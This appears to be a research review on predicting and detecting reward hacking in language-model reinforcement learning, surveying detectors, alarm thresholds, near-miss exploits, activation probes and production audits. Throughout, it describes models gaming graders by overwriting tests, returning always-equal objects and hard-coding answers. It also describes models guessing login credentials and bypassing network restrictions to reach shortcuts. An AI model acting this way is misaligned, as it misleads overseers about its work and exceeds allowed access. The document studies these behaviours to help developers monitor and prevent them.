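If a score falls by 3 points when the bullet points are removed and by 1 point when the wording changes, the format share is 0.75. The test flags outputs with a share above 0.6. The full system also tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, and checks whether correct answers rest on invalid reasoning.

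Akter and colleagues report that their system had 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall (the share of real cases it catches) on 1,200 labelled outputs from language models. Those figures match the best of their eight combinations of task and judge, and the average over all eight is about 72% precision and 76% recall. A detector that used only length had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.53, compared with 0.73 for the full system. On 2,156 labelled episodes from games, simulated robots and similar environments, a related system had 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall, but some of its detectors used the true score.

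These results measure how well the system recognizes hacking in existing outputs. For early warning, Akter and colleagues report that alarms came a median of three checkpoints, in runs of ten, before the model began to lose more than half of its comparisons in human ratings. That lead is measured against the visible decline in quality, not the onset of hacking. In their examples, the alarm came after the correlation between judge and human scores had fallen by 0.12 to 0.15, so the judge was already becoming less reliable.

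Even this lead may be hard to get in practice. Tracking the correlation requires new human scores throughout training, although Akter and colleagues describe human labels as optional after an initial calibration. Their procedure also reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms before the sixth, but the two alarms whose timing they report came at checkpoints 3 and 4. Waiting until checkpoint 6 would have shortened the lead by two or three checkpoints.

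Used alone, the format test also misses exploits that survive reformatting. It caught only 12 to 18% of outputs with confident falsehoods, flattery or invented citations, while the correlation tracker caught 67 to 71% of them.

### Predicting the next checkpoint

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) tested early warning more directly, using only measurements from before the change. It analysed saved outputs from language models about the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The data contained 1,920 transitions, each comparing a model's answers to one prompt at two successive checkpoints. A transition counted as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while a Claude judge's score fell.

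Abahana trained a classifier to predict these transitions from the earlier checkpoint's reward, judge scores, KL, length, repetition and similar measurements. It achieved an AUROC of 0.82 on held-out transitions, 6.6% of which were hacking. It caught about 30 of the 38 hacking transitions (78.9% recall) and raised about 150 false alarms (16.7% precision). A second type of classifier had almost the same AUROC, 0.81, but its threshold was so strict that it caught only about 4 of the 38.

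Regression to the mean may explain part of this success. In the first classifier, a high judge score was the strongest sign of future hacking, and a low reward was also a sign. An unusually high score tends to fall at the next checkpoint and an unusually low reward tends to rise, even if both are changing at random. Hacking is defined here as a falling score and a rising reward, so the classifier could do fairly well without detecting any tendency to exploit the reward. Abahana doesn't test this explanation.

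The random split also put transitions from the same prompts and runs in both the training and test data, so the result may not carry over to a new run. Once the classifier accounted for the other measurements, higher KL predicted slightly less hacking, which is another reason not to use drift alone as an alarm. Abahana recommends using such predictions to decide which outputs to review more closely.

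### Abrupt transitions and critical slowing down

How easily an exploit can be predicted depends partly on whether the agent's behavior changes gradually. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) varied the size of reinforcement learning agents, how finely they could control their actions, how noisy their observations were and how long they trained. More capable agents often earned more reward but had a lower true score. In some cases, the true score fell sharply once capability passed a threshold, so the trend among weaker agents would have given little warning. The paper therefore proposed anomaly detection, in which a monitor has to recognize an aberrant agent, and offered several simple detectors as a starting point.

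Research on ecosystems and the climate suggests that some abrupt transitions have an early sign, called critical slowing down. As a state becomes less stable, the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. If a disturbance shrinks by half at each step, 12.5% of it remains after three steps, but if it shrinks by only a tenth, 73% remains. Slower recovery makes successive measurements more alike, which raises their autocorrelation. It also lets disturbances build up, which raises the variance.

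*Learning from the past* (2024) notes that researchers have found many limitations to these signs, even in fields that use them widely. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) describes systems in which variance and autocorrelation fall before a transition instead of rising.

The evidence that this works for reward hacking is very thin. *Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* (Chauhan, 2025), a report on a personal blog, tracked the hacking rate at five levels of problem difficulty and raised an alarm when the rate's autocorrelation passed 0.7. It reports no false alarms and average warning times of 700 to 2,800 steps before hacking began. But it lists only eight onsets of hacking, and the alarm caught six. When the reward depended only on the final answer, as in most of the runs discussed so far, the alarm caught one of three.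 Chauhan describes one 50-step run as real training and does not explain how the report obtained onsets as late as step 8,000.

The method also needs a measurement of the hacking rate, so it cannot find an unknown exploit. A developer who has that measurement could set an alarm on the rate itself, and Chauhan does not compare the method with such an alarm. A rising rate can also raise autocorrelation directly if the analysis does not fully remove the trend.

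There is also a theoretical problem, because critical slowing down requires a stable state that gradually loses its stability. An exploit with a positive expected advantage from the start tends to grow as soon as the model samples it, so there is no stable exploit-free state to weaken. The theory would fit better if training first suppressed an exploit and later began to favour it.

### Choosing when to raise the alarm

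Suppose a detector flags 80% of exploits and 6% of honest answers, roughly like the system Akter and colleagues tested. With 256 rollouts per step and no exploits, it would still flag about 15 answers per step, so the number of flags that triggers an alarm needs to be higher than that. The table compares three triggers over a 300-step run. It assumes that flags are independent and that the alarm goes off when the average number of flags reaches the trigger. Lead time is the number of steps from the alarm until exploits fill half of the rollouts.

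| Flags needed in one step | False alarms in a healthy run | Exploit share at the alarm | Lead if the exploit spreads slowly | Lead if it spreads quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42 | 2.4% | 74 steps | 16 steps |
| 24 | 6 | 4.6% | 61 steps | 13 steps |
| 31 | 0.05 | 8.3% | 48 steps | 10 steps |

The exploit's log-odds grow by 0.05 per step in the slow case and 0.23 in the fast case. At the faster rate, an exploit goes from 1% to 50% in 20 steps, about as fast as "silver" spread.

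Raising the alarm threshold from 24 flags to 31 shortens the warning by 13 steps in the slow case and 3 in the fast one, but it reduces false alarms from six per healthy run to about one in every 20 healthy runs. The stricter alarm is clearly better if each alarm stops training. If an alarm only saves a checkpoint and starts a small automated review, six false alarms per run may be acceptable in exchange for the extra steps. With a fast exploit, even the most sensitive alarm leaves only 16 steps to respond, so the developers would need to decide in advance what an alarm should trigger.

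## Failed, partial and accidental exploits as warnings

An alarm that counts exploits leaves little time to respond when the exploit spreads quickly. Near-misses might give an earlier warning if they become common before the exploit does. They come in three kinds:

- A failed attempt tries the exploit and earns nothing. For example, a program replaces the grader's tests with its own and then fails those too.
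- A partial success satisfies the grader but does only part of the task, like a sorting program that works on the short lists in a weak test suite and breaks on long ones.
- An accidental exploit earns reward without doing the task, but nothing in the output suggests an intention to cheat. If a grader passes any program that runs for too long, it will reward slow code written in good faith.

A failed attempt at an exploit shows that the model is sampling the behaviour, but training does not reinforce it. The attempt gets the same reward as an honest failure, so if another sample in its group succeeds, the update makes the behaviour less likely. A partial success or an accidental exploit gets the same reward as a correct answer, so training can reinforce it.

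The success rate of exploit attempts matters as well as their number. By the formula for expected advantage, training reinforces attempts on average only if they earn reward more often than answers in general. If 15% of all answers earn reward and attempts succeed 5% of the time, their average advantage is −0.28 and they should become rarer. If they succeed 95% of the time, their average advantage is 2.2 and they should spread quickly.

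### Replacing the tests on LeetCode problems

Wong and colleagues labelled attempted exploits separately from successful ones in their coding environment. The environment has a loophole, called Overwrite, that lets a program replace the real tests by defining its own test function. A rollout earns 3 points if it passes whichever tests run, plus 0.5 if the code compiles.

| Program | Replaces the tests? | Result | Reward |
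|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Yes | Passes its own tests (an exploit) | 3.5 |
| Wrong | Yes | Fails its own tests (a failed attempt) | 0.5 |
| Correct | Yes | Passes both sets of tests | 3.5 |
| Correct | No | Passes the real tests | 3.5 |
| Wrong | No | Fails the real tests | 0.5 |

*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier account of this environment by the same researchers, describes 200-step runs of Qwen3-4B. Before training, 0.09% of the model's answers were exploits or attempted exploits, which is about one every four steps at 256 rollouts per step. The model found the loophole in every run without a countermeasure, and exploits outnumbered correct programs after about 80 to 100 steps.

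Attempts rose alongside exploits in these runs, so counting attempts would probably have added little warning. However, the post defines an attempt as any effort to replace the function, including successful ones, so the two counts would tend to rise together even if failed attempts had followed a different trend.

The third row of the table may be a more useful warning. Replacing the tests adds nothing to a correct program's reward, but training still reinforces the replacement along with the solution. After training, 79% of the model's answers to test problems were exploits, and another 14% were correct programs that also replaced the tests.

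Another experiment suggests that near-misses can help cause exploiting. Wong and colleagues used the true labels to remove every full exploit before each update, so training never reinforced one directly. In their first runs, with three seeds, the exploit rate rose slightly during training, but only to 0.9%. When they later ran ten seeds, exploiting broke out in four. In the one they plot, failed attempts and correct programs with replaced tests came to make up most of the remaining rollouts.

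They explain that filtering out exploits doesn't teach the model to avoid them, because the model isn't penalised for them. The filter may also have made replacing the tests look more successful than it was. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems, and its wrong programs pass their own replacement tests three times out of four. Of 100 answers that leave the tests alone, 20 earn reward and 80 fail. Of 100 answers that replace the tests, 20 are correct, 60 are exploits that the filter removes, and 20 fail. Half of the remaining answers with replaced tests earn reward, compared with a fifth of the answers that leave the tests alone, so training favours replacing the tests.

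A forecaster would also need to know whether near-misses rose in the six runs where exploiting did not break out. If they rose just as much in those runs, near-misses would be a cause of exploiting in some runs but would not reliably predict which ones.

### Attempts that fade before exploiting begins

In another study with the same kind of loophole and the same rewards, the models attempted the exploit well before they succeeded. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard LeetCode problems. They chose these models because both came out before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became a standard part of training.

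From the first step, a large share of rollouts rewrote the tests, but most of these failed their own rewritten tests. Rewriting became less common between about steps 10 and 25, while the models mostly tried to solve the problems. From about step 25 it returned, this time with a test function that only printed a success message, which nearly always worked. Wu and Tang saw the same sequence in all five seeds of both models. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini exploited the loophole on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 79%.

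A developer who counted failed attempts would have had about 25 steps of warning, but the count fell during the last 15 of them, so the danger would have seemed to have passed. The formula predicts this pattern because rewrites that usually fail have a negative expected advantage when honest solutions do better, while rewrites that always pass have a large positive advantage.

The early rewrites may not have been attempts to cheat. In one example from step 5, the model wrote three ordinary checks for a program that decides whether two strings are exactly one edit apart. The check marked as failing wrongly expected the answer "no" for "abc" and "abdc", which differ by one inserted letter. The model seems to have been testing its own code, as many programmers do.

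Wu and Tang suggest that the period of honest work taught the models what kind of output would pass, which led them to a better exploit. They don't test this explanation. A simpler explanation is that a few early rewrites already printed a success message without checking anything, and training selected those. Counting the two kinds of rewrite separately, starting at the first step, would help decide between these explanations and also give a better warning than a single count.

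Whether exploiting returned also depended on how much reward the model earned by solving problems honestly. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding honest solutions and exploiting never took over. Llama solved fewer of these problems and still returned to rewriting the tests. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10 out of 256. Lower limits shortened the honest period and made successful exploiting start earlier in both models. The same number of early exploit attempts is therefore more worrying on problems that the model can rarely solve.

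### Partly correct programs

Beigi and colleagues found that partial successes became more common before open exploits took over. They count a program as a partial success if it scores at least 80% on a weak test suite and between 10% and 80% on the full one. Early in the training of their 14-billion-parameter model, most programs that passed the weak suite also did well on the full one. Those programs then became less common as partial successes increased, and exploits took over later.

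The scores show the same change. The average score on the full suite peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and eventually fell to 0.12, while the score on the weak suite rose to 0.86. Onset came near step 164, about 64 steps after the full-suite score began to fall.

This is a long lead, but a developer needs the full test suite to recognize a partial success, and that suite would also show the fall in the true score directly. The categories also depend on a cutoff, since a program that passes 12% of the full suite is a partial success and one that passes 8% is an exploit. The shift from partial successes to exploits could therefore be partly a gradual decline in quality that crosses the cutoff.

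Partial successes can also be common without leading to a full exploit. In Zhang's runs with leaky test suites, the share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests stayed about the same, because their mistakes had little in common. A steady level of partial success is therefore weak evidence of danger, but a rising level is more worrying, especially if many of the programs fail in the same way.

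### Exploits without signs of intent

EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". Early in training, most of the reasoning contained no such word.

| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Share with no exploit-related word | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 99% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
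| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

The true share at checkpoint 6 could be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%, because the estimate rests on only four exploits. The change between the other two checkpoints is much clearer. If the shares measured there hold for all exploits at those checkpoints, exploits without such words rose about fourfold, from 0.28% to 1.1% of attempts, while those with them rose more than thirtyfold, from 0.17% to 5.5%. Apparently deliberate exploits accounted for most of the growth, although accidental ones were more common at first.

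A word search is a crude test of intent, because a model can plan an exploit without using any of the listed words. This model also learned from examples of exploits rather than from rewards. In reinforcement learning, an accidental exploit could start the growth in exploits, because it earns the same reward as a deliberate one.

In an example from Beigi and colleagues, one exploit changed from apparently innocent to deliberate. At step 40, the model returned an object that compares as equal to anything, and reasoned that this was a correct solution. By step 80 it was unsure. At step 140 it acknowledged that the object did not solve the problem but submitted it because the tests would accept it. A monitor looking for an admission of cheating would have missed the exploit at step 40, about 120 steps before onset.

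Some types of exploit require little or no intent. EleutherAI left two types out of its main analyses because they often came from poor code: programs that fit only a small set of tests, and programs that ran slowly enough to trigger an automatic pass. Developers should still count such cases because they reveal a flaw in the grader that a model could learn to use on purpose.

But the most common accidental exploit early in a run may not be the one that spreads. In Deng and colleagues' runs with visible examples, careless algorithms were more common at first, but hard-coded answers eventually overtook them.

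A difference in success rates could explain this. Suppose 30% of all answers earn reward. Careless algorithms make up 40% of answers and happen to fit the examples 10% of the time, while hard-coded answers make up 1% and fit them 95% of the time. Careless algorithms then produce about four times as many false passes, yet their average advantage is −0.44, compared with 1.4 for hard-coded answers. Hard-coding also works on almost any prompt with visible examples, whereas each careless mistake fits the examples only on particular problems.

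Telling the two apart can require judgement. Deng and colleagues describe two programs as shortcuts or hard-coding. One returns 0 for an input of 1 and otherwise returns the input unchanged, and the other reverses a list of strings and joins them. A reader could take the second for a poor attempt at the problem. A forecaster who merged the categories would have mostly measured the behaviour that was about to fade.

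### Which near-misses to count

No published study appears to have tested across many runs whether the rate of near misses predicts the onset of an exploit. The evidence comes from the order of events in a few sets of runs, so any advice about what to count relies partly on reasoning about how GRPO works.

Rewarded near-misses deserve the most attention, because training can reinforce them before anyone notices an exploit. They include accidental exploits that repeat the same trick across prompts, partial successes that are becoming more common, and correct programs that also interfere with the grader. Failed attempts are worth logging as evidence that the model is sampling the behaviour, but a fall in their number does not show that the risk has fallen. For each type, a developer can compare the share that earns reward with the share for all answers, because a rare type that nearly always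 succeeds is more dangerous than a common one that usually fails.

Deng and colleagues recorded the text, reward and label of every rollout in their 325 runs and plan to release the data, which may soon make a proper test possible. Researchers would first have to relabel the Overwrite runs, because one category there contains both exploits and failed attempts. They could then count each type of near-miss in, say, the first 20 steps and check whether these counts predict onset better than the number of successful exploits in the same steps.

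Comparing runs of the same recipe with different seeds would be most informative. These runs share a starting model, so its starting rate cannot explain why one run reaches onset before another, but differences in their early near-misses might.

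## Questioning the model and reading its activations

A model may learn how its grader works before it acts on that knowledge. If so, asking the model about the grader could give a warning before exploits appear in its programs. Beigi and colleagues tested this idea in their coding runs. They measured the model's ability to judge whether a program is correct, predict whether the grader would accept it, and explain how a wrong program could pass. They call these three abilities together proxy reward internalization, because the grader's score is a proxy for success at the real task.

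### Three ways to measure the same abilities

The grader was a weak test suite with three known exploits. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit before the tests finish, or change a configuration file that the testing software loads.

Beigi and colleagues first looked at the reasoning the model wrote during training. Two judging models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored it from 0 to 5 for each ability and gave credit only for what the text expressed.

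At each checkpoint, they also showed the model the same set of exploits and asked whether each program solves the task, whether a limited grader would accept it, and whether there is a concrete way it could pass despite being wrong. The model saw no test results. The same judges scored its answers, and the combined score is the share of exploits on which all three answers got at least 4. The set of exploits is fixed, so this score cannot rise just because the model has started writing more exploits.

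The last measurement used linear probes on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. A linear probe finds a direction in these numbers that separates one kind of example from another. Beigi and colleagues fitted a probe for each ability at step 200, using the scored answers as labels, then applied the probes unchanged to other checkpoints. The probes separated high-scoring from low-scoring examples with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, and 0.81 to 0.86 on kinds of exploit left out of the fitting.

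### The order in which the scores rose

This table gives the step at which each ability emerged, using a threshold of 0.25 for the direct questions. Exploiting began near step 164.

| Ability | Direct questions | Activations | Lead of direct questions over onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 27 | 22 | 137 steps |
| Predicting the grader | 47 | 43 | 117 steps |
| Explaining the exploit | 103 | 96 | 61 steps |

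The signal with the longest lead is the least useful, because the judges scored how clearly the model assessed a program, regardless of whether the assessment was right. In its reasoning at step 40, after the first ability had passed its threshold, the model still defended 82% of the fixed exploits as correct solutions. It acknowledged that the output was wrong in only 11% of its reasoning, compared with 74% by step 200. The early rise may therefore show only that the model had learned to give confident, specific answers.

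The lead for explaining the exploit is better evidence, because even a confident answer scores low on this ability if it finds no way for the program to cheat the grader. But the question itself raises the possibility of cheating, so a model may answer it well without ever thinking of cheating while writing a program.

The activations changed 4 to 7 steps before the answers did, but a developer could not have used this extra warning in the same run because the probes came from step 200, after onset. To provide a forecast, the probes would have to work on a later run.

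Reading the model's reasoning gave less warning than asking it directly, because about a third of the exploit explanations that direct questions elicited were missing from the reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared early and late checkpoints from reinforcement learning and found that reasoning about the evaluation became more common, while readable signs of reward-seeking stayed roughly flat. The paper's preferred explanation is that reward-seeking did grow, but long reasoning about the evaluation made it harder to tell why the model acted. If so, a flat trend in those signs is weak evidence that reward-seeking isn't growing.

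### How well the combined score forecasts exploiting

On the average curves, onset came within about 20 steps after the combined score reached 0.55, within about 40 steps after it reached 0.35, and more than 60 steps after it reached 0.15. But both the score and the exploit rate rise during training, so either one would appear to predict the other. Beigi and colleagues therefore grouped 200 pre-onset checkpoints by both score and current exploit rate. The table gives the average exploit rate 20 steps later.

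| Combined score | Exploit rate now under 5% | Now 5 to 15% | Now 15 to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints that rarely exploited but had a high score later exploited more than checkpoints that already exploited 15 to 30% of the time but had a low score (37% versus 25%). A monitor that only counted exploits would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order.

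The left-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks because "under 5%" covers very different rates. If the exploit's log-odds grew by 0.13 per step regardless of the score, a checkpoint at 4% would reach 36% after 20 steps, and one at 0.4% would reach 5%. Those figures almost exactly match the results for high and low scores, so the score might only be separating checkpoints with higher starting rates from those with lower ones.

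This explanation fails for the right-hand column. Even if every low-scoring checkpoint had started at 15% and every high-scoring one at 30%, the starting rates would have differed by only 0.9 in log-odds. The outcomes, 25% and 63%, differ by 1.6, so equal growth could not have produced them. The score therefore seems to contain some information about how fast exploiting will spread.

The score may still partly reflect how long the run has been training. Checkpoints with high scores tend to come later in training, and the comparison does not hold the step number fixed. If most runs reach onset near step 164, a forecaster could do fairly well from the step number alone. To add information beyond that, the score would need to predict which of two runs at the same step will reach onset first.

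The 200 checkpoints are also not independent tests. If each run supplied 20 of them, they would come from only ten runs, and one unusually fast run could account for many of the checkpoints in a cell. The lead of about 40 steps comes from curves averaged over runs, so we can infer little from it about the shortest warning any one run would have given.

Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold used to measure that lead descriptive, meaning it summarizes curves they had already seen. They report that nearby thresholds give the same order of events. A stricter test would fix the threshold first, then train new runs and count the alarms that were not followed by an onset.

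A threshold chosen for one model may also not suit another. At the end of training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a score of 0.10 and an exploit rate of 8%, while the 14-billion-parameter model was higher on both, at 0.78 and 65%. But Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score, 0.82, and exploited only 48% of the time, the same rate as the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 0.62. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training partly suppresses exploiting in a model that understands its grader well.

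### What happened when the reward changed

Beigi and colleagues copied the model at step 180, when the score was 0.74 and the exploit rate was 40%, and continued training the copies with different rewards. They did not notify the copies of the change.

With the true score as the reward, exploiting fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the combined score stayed near 0.73. In the original training, a score that high meant that exploiting would begin in less than 20 steps, so the earlier calibration would have given a false alarm. A high score shows that the model can explain how to exploit a grader. Whether the model will exploit one also depends on whether exploits earn reward, which the developer has to find out by auditing the grader.

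After 80 steps with the true score, Beigi and colleagues restored the flawed grader. Exploiting passed the onset threshold again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. They link this fast return to the high score, but the model was still exploiting 3% of the time when the flawed grader was restored. Under the simple growth rule above, which ignores the score, that rate would rise to about 35% in 22 steps. A fairer comparison would be to restore the flawed grader for two models with the same exploit rate but different scores.

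Such a comparison would also be useful before training, because developers often start a new run from a model that has already gone through reinforcement learning. A model that seldom exploits its repaired grader might still, within a few dozen steps, exploit a new grader that has an old flaw. Asking the model direct questions could reveal this before the first update.

Over 70 steps of training with random rewards, the score instead fell from 0.74 back towards 0.15, which Beigi and colleagues describe as the honest baseline. More training therefore does not always raise the score, but a step count might still forecast onset as well as the score does while the flawed grader is in use.

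The questions may also help predict which exploit comes next. In the three copies where only one kind of exploit still worked, the model became better at explaining that exploit 12 to 17 steps before it began using it more often. The warning was shorter than in the original run, and the model was already exploiting heavily.

### A new ability or an old one

Zhang objects that a rising score of this kind cannot show whether training created a tendency or selected one the model already had. If a model sometimes reasons about graders before training, and gets higher reward when it does, training will make that reasoning more common without teaching the model anything new.

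A developer could measure the rate of an old tendency before the run, if it is common enough to show up in samples. But if training creates the ability, samples from the starting model would miss it, and the developer would have to keep questioning the model as it trains.

Wu and Tang provide some evidence for selection. They built directions for three concepts (taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated) from pairs of sentences unrelated to code. They rebuilt the directions after reinforcement learning with and without access to the loophole. The old and new directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical. So the models already represented these concepts, and training changed how strongly they used one of them. The shortcut reading rose along with the exploit rate in runs with the loophole and stayed flat in runs without it. The reading for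 awareness of evaluation rose moderately in one model and barely moved in the other.

But Zhang points out that a model can represent a shortcut without ever taking one, and therefore sampled untrained models on 11 recurring errors from the experiment with leaky test suites. For 9 of the 11, the untrained models produced the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained ones, counting only wrong programs that the weak tests accepted. This is direct evidence of selection, but only for ordinary coding mistakes in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and it does not show where a larger model gets the ability to explain an exploit.

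Asking the model directly avoids part of the objection, because it judges the same programs at every checkpoint, but selection could still affect its answers. A baseline of 0.15 suggests that models can answer all three questions well on about one exploit in seven without having learned to exploit the grader. Beigi and colleagues themselves say that training "amplifies" the ability, which is compatible with selection. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the starting model each question a hundred times. If a few answers already explained the exploit, training would only have to make such answers more common.

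The strongest evidence that the score measures more than a side effect comes from ablation, which removes the corresponding directions from the model's activations. Removing all three directions lowered the exploit rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Coding accuracy on problems with no grader to exploit fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, whereas removing a direction for coding success lowered it to 0.44.

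So the model seems to use these representations when it exploits the grader. The ablation does not refute Zhang, because the model could use them whether training created them or selected them. The ablation also made ordinary failures more common and reduced the number of programs that do only enough to pass the weak tests, which suggests that the directions also support other ways of working towards the grader's approval.

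### Monitoring a single answer

Activations can also reveal an exploit while the model is still writing it. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They trained a classifier to tell the two versions of each model apart using the activations at each token. They then tested it on new versions whose training data contained 5 to 90% hacking examples. Averaged over a whole answer, its results agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's labels, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.95.

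In Llama, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. Falcon resembled Qwen when few of its training examples showed hacking and had a steadier signal when many did. A monitor that stopped answers after the first hundred tokens might suit Llama but miss much of the signal in Qwen.

Detecting an exploit partway through an answer can keep it from reaching a user, but it gives almost no warning of when exploits will begin during training. If a monitor recognizes an exploit after 64 tokens instead of 500, the developer learns about that rollout a little sooner, but the number of exploits in the training step is the same. Predicting when exploits will begin requires a signal that changes before they appear in the rollouts. The classifier of Wilhelm and colleagues also requires a version of the model that already hacks, which a developer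 won't have before the first run.

A small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, shows how large this difference can be. It trained a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic, using a grader that also accepted one wrong number. The model ignored this loophole until the prompt contained the number and an example of copying it. Copying then became the model's main behavior within about five steps. A probe on the finished answers detected the exploit with an AUROC of 0.998, but checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt detected it perfectly. Just before the model began to answer, the probe's AUROC was 0.565, barely better than guessing. The result comes from one seed and an exploit that was obvious in the output, so probes may be more useful for exploits that look like honest work.

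Long tasks leave more time for a signal to build up before an exploit. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted each other, so a model could pass only by cheating. They built an activation direction for "this task is going badly" from stories about everyday jobs such as tuning a piano, with no examples of cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, the signal along this direction in attempts that ended in cheating diverged from the signal in other attempts about five turns before the first edit to the tests. The rise in the signal distinguished 48 cheating attempts from 48 others with an AUROC of 0.77. Subtracting a moderate amount of the direction lowered cheating on one task from 97% to 39%.

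No fixed alarm level would have worked, because 73% of the attempts without cheating also reached the level at which others cheated. In GPT-OSS-20B, readings were as high in honest failures as in cheating attempts. The experiment used finished models, so it could not test whether the signal predicts the onset of cheating during training. But the signal appears before any exploit and can be measured without a list of exploits, so it is worth recording in the honest rollouts of a training run. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that rewarding exploits on impossible tasks could strengthen the link between a failing task and cheating. Researchers could test this by checking whether the same reading is followed by cheating more often at later checkpoints, and whether that change begins before onset.

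## Runs in which nobody planted the exploit

Most forecasts described so far concerned exploits that researchers had planted or knew about before the run. Developers of large models train them on many environments at once, and the models find exploits that nobody had thought of. No developer appears to have published a forecast of reward hacking in a large run and then compared it with the outcome. The closest evidence comes from audits that missed exploits which later earned reward.

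### Exploits that passed the audit

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes such a case. Some training tasks required the model to operate a computer through its graphical interface. In a small fraction of the training mix, the computer opened on a login screen and the prompt gave no working credentials. This encouraged the model to guess common usernames and passwords or, in more extreme cases, to create new access keys. Staff noticed the problem fairly early in the run by reading transcripts.

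Anthropic had tested new environments adversarially before training, but says the tests missed these exploits for two reasons. The models it used as attackers were older and too weak to find some of the exploits, and it had not retested older environments after improving the tests. Anthropic then checked every computer-use environment and flagged about half of them for encouraging hacks or making them possible.

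Guessing credentials was probably not rare. Anthropic later gave its models other computer-use tasks behind a login screen, and every production model it tested tried to guess the credentials in every attempt. So sampling an earlier model on the faulty tasks would probably have revealed the behaviour before the run, if someone had known which tasks to check. Other exploits were too hard for the older models, which fits Zhong and colleagues' suggestion that an attacker should be from the same generation as the model in training. However, Anthropic reports that weaker models find more of these exploits when given much more computation and better instructions.

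Auditors also have to keep up with the number of environments. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was already reviewing all environments automatically before and during runs. But by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could check them, and reward hacks and faulty settings began "outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

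Anthropic later trained a large model on 80 production environments that it knew were exploitable, and the model learned to hack (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*). Models had already exploited some of these environments in real runs, and quality reviewers had found others exploitable. The environments that only reviewers had flagged could be used to test forecasting. If the new model exploited most of them, the reviewers' findings would be good predictors of what a run learns.

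### Exploits that matter without taking over

In a large run, an exploit can be a problem long before it reaches the onset thresholds used in small experiments. Anthropic estimates that Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of training episodes on a large family of coding environments, compared with 0.12 to 0.44% for earlier models. Cheating here means getting answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. The rate stayed roughly level throughout the run, so there was no onset to predict for these environments as a whole. But the average could be this low even if the model cheated in most episodes of a few environments. A developer with thousands of environments therefore needs a forecast for each one more than a single forecast for the whole run.

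Attempts to cheat were far more common, at 20 to 28% of episodes on the environments that recent models shared. The formula for expected advantage suggests that attempts should fade if they rarely earn reward. In a long episode, however, a model can search for the answers, find nothing, and then solve the task honestly. Training would reinforce the search along with the solution, which may explain why attempts can stay common even when few succeed.

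In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned these habits. An earlier warning could have saved up to three days of training.

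Some exploits are so rare that only a very large review is likely to find them. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. In about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to bypass network restrictions to download data that would give it a shortcut, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. If the starting model had succeeded at the same rate, 4,000 samples would have had a 67% chance of containing no success, while 300,000 would have contained about 30. A review of that size is practical during training because the transcripts already exist, but by then the run may have been rewarding the exploit for some time.

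### Models that were told about the exploit

In 2025, Anthropic studied reward hacking in coding environments from its own production training, mainly to learn whether the hacking leads to wider misbehaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the study with open models. In both studies, the model learned about the exploits from its prompt or from earlier training on synthetic documents that described them, such as invented news articles and blog posts. The time to onset in these runs therefore measures how quickly a model adopts an exploit it has read about, and excludes most of the time it would need to discover the exploit unaided.

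Even with this help, the outcome varied between models.

| Source of the model's knowledge | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) | GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that describes the exploits and forbids them | Learned to hack in most settings | Learned to hack in most settings, 120B less consistently |
| Synthetic documents | Learned to hack with both seeds | Did not learn to hack |
| Both | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

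In one of the prompted runs, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to exploit the grader and then stopped doing so. A forecast of this exploit would have been right or wrong depending on when someone checked.

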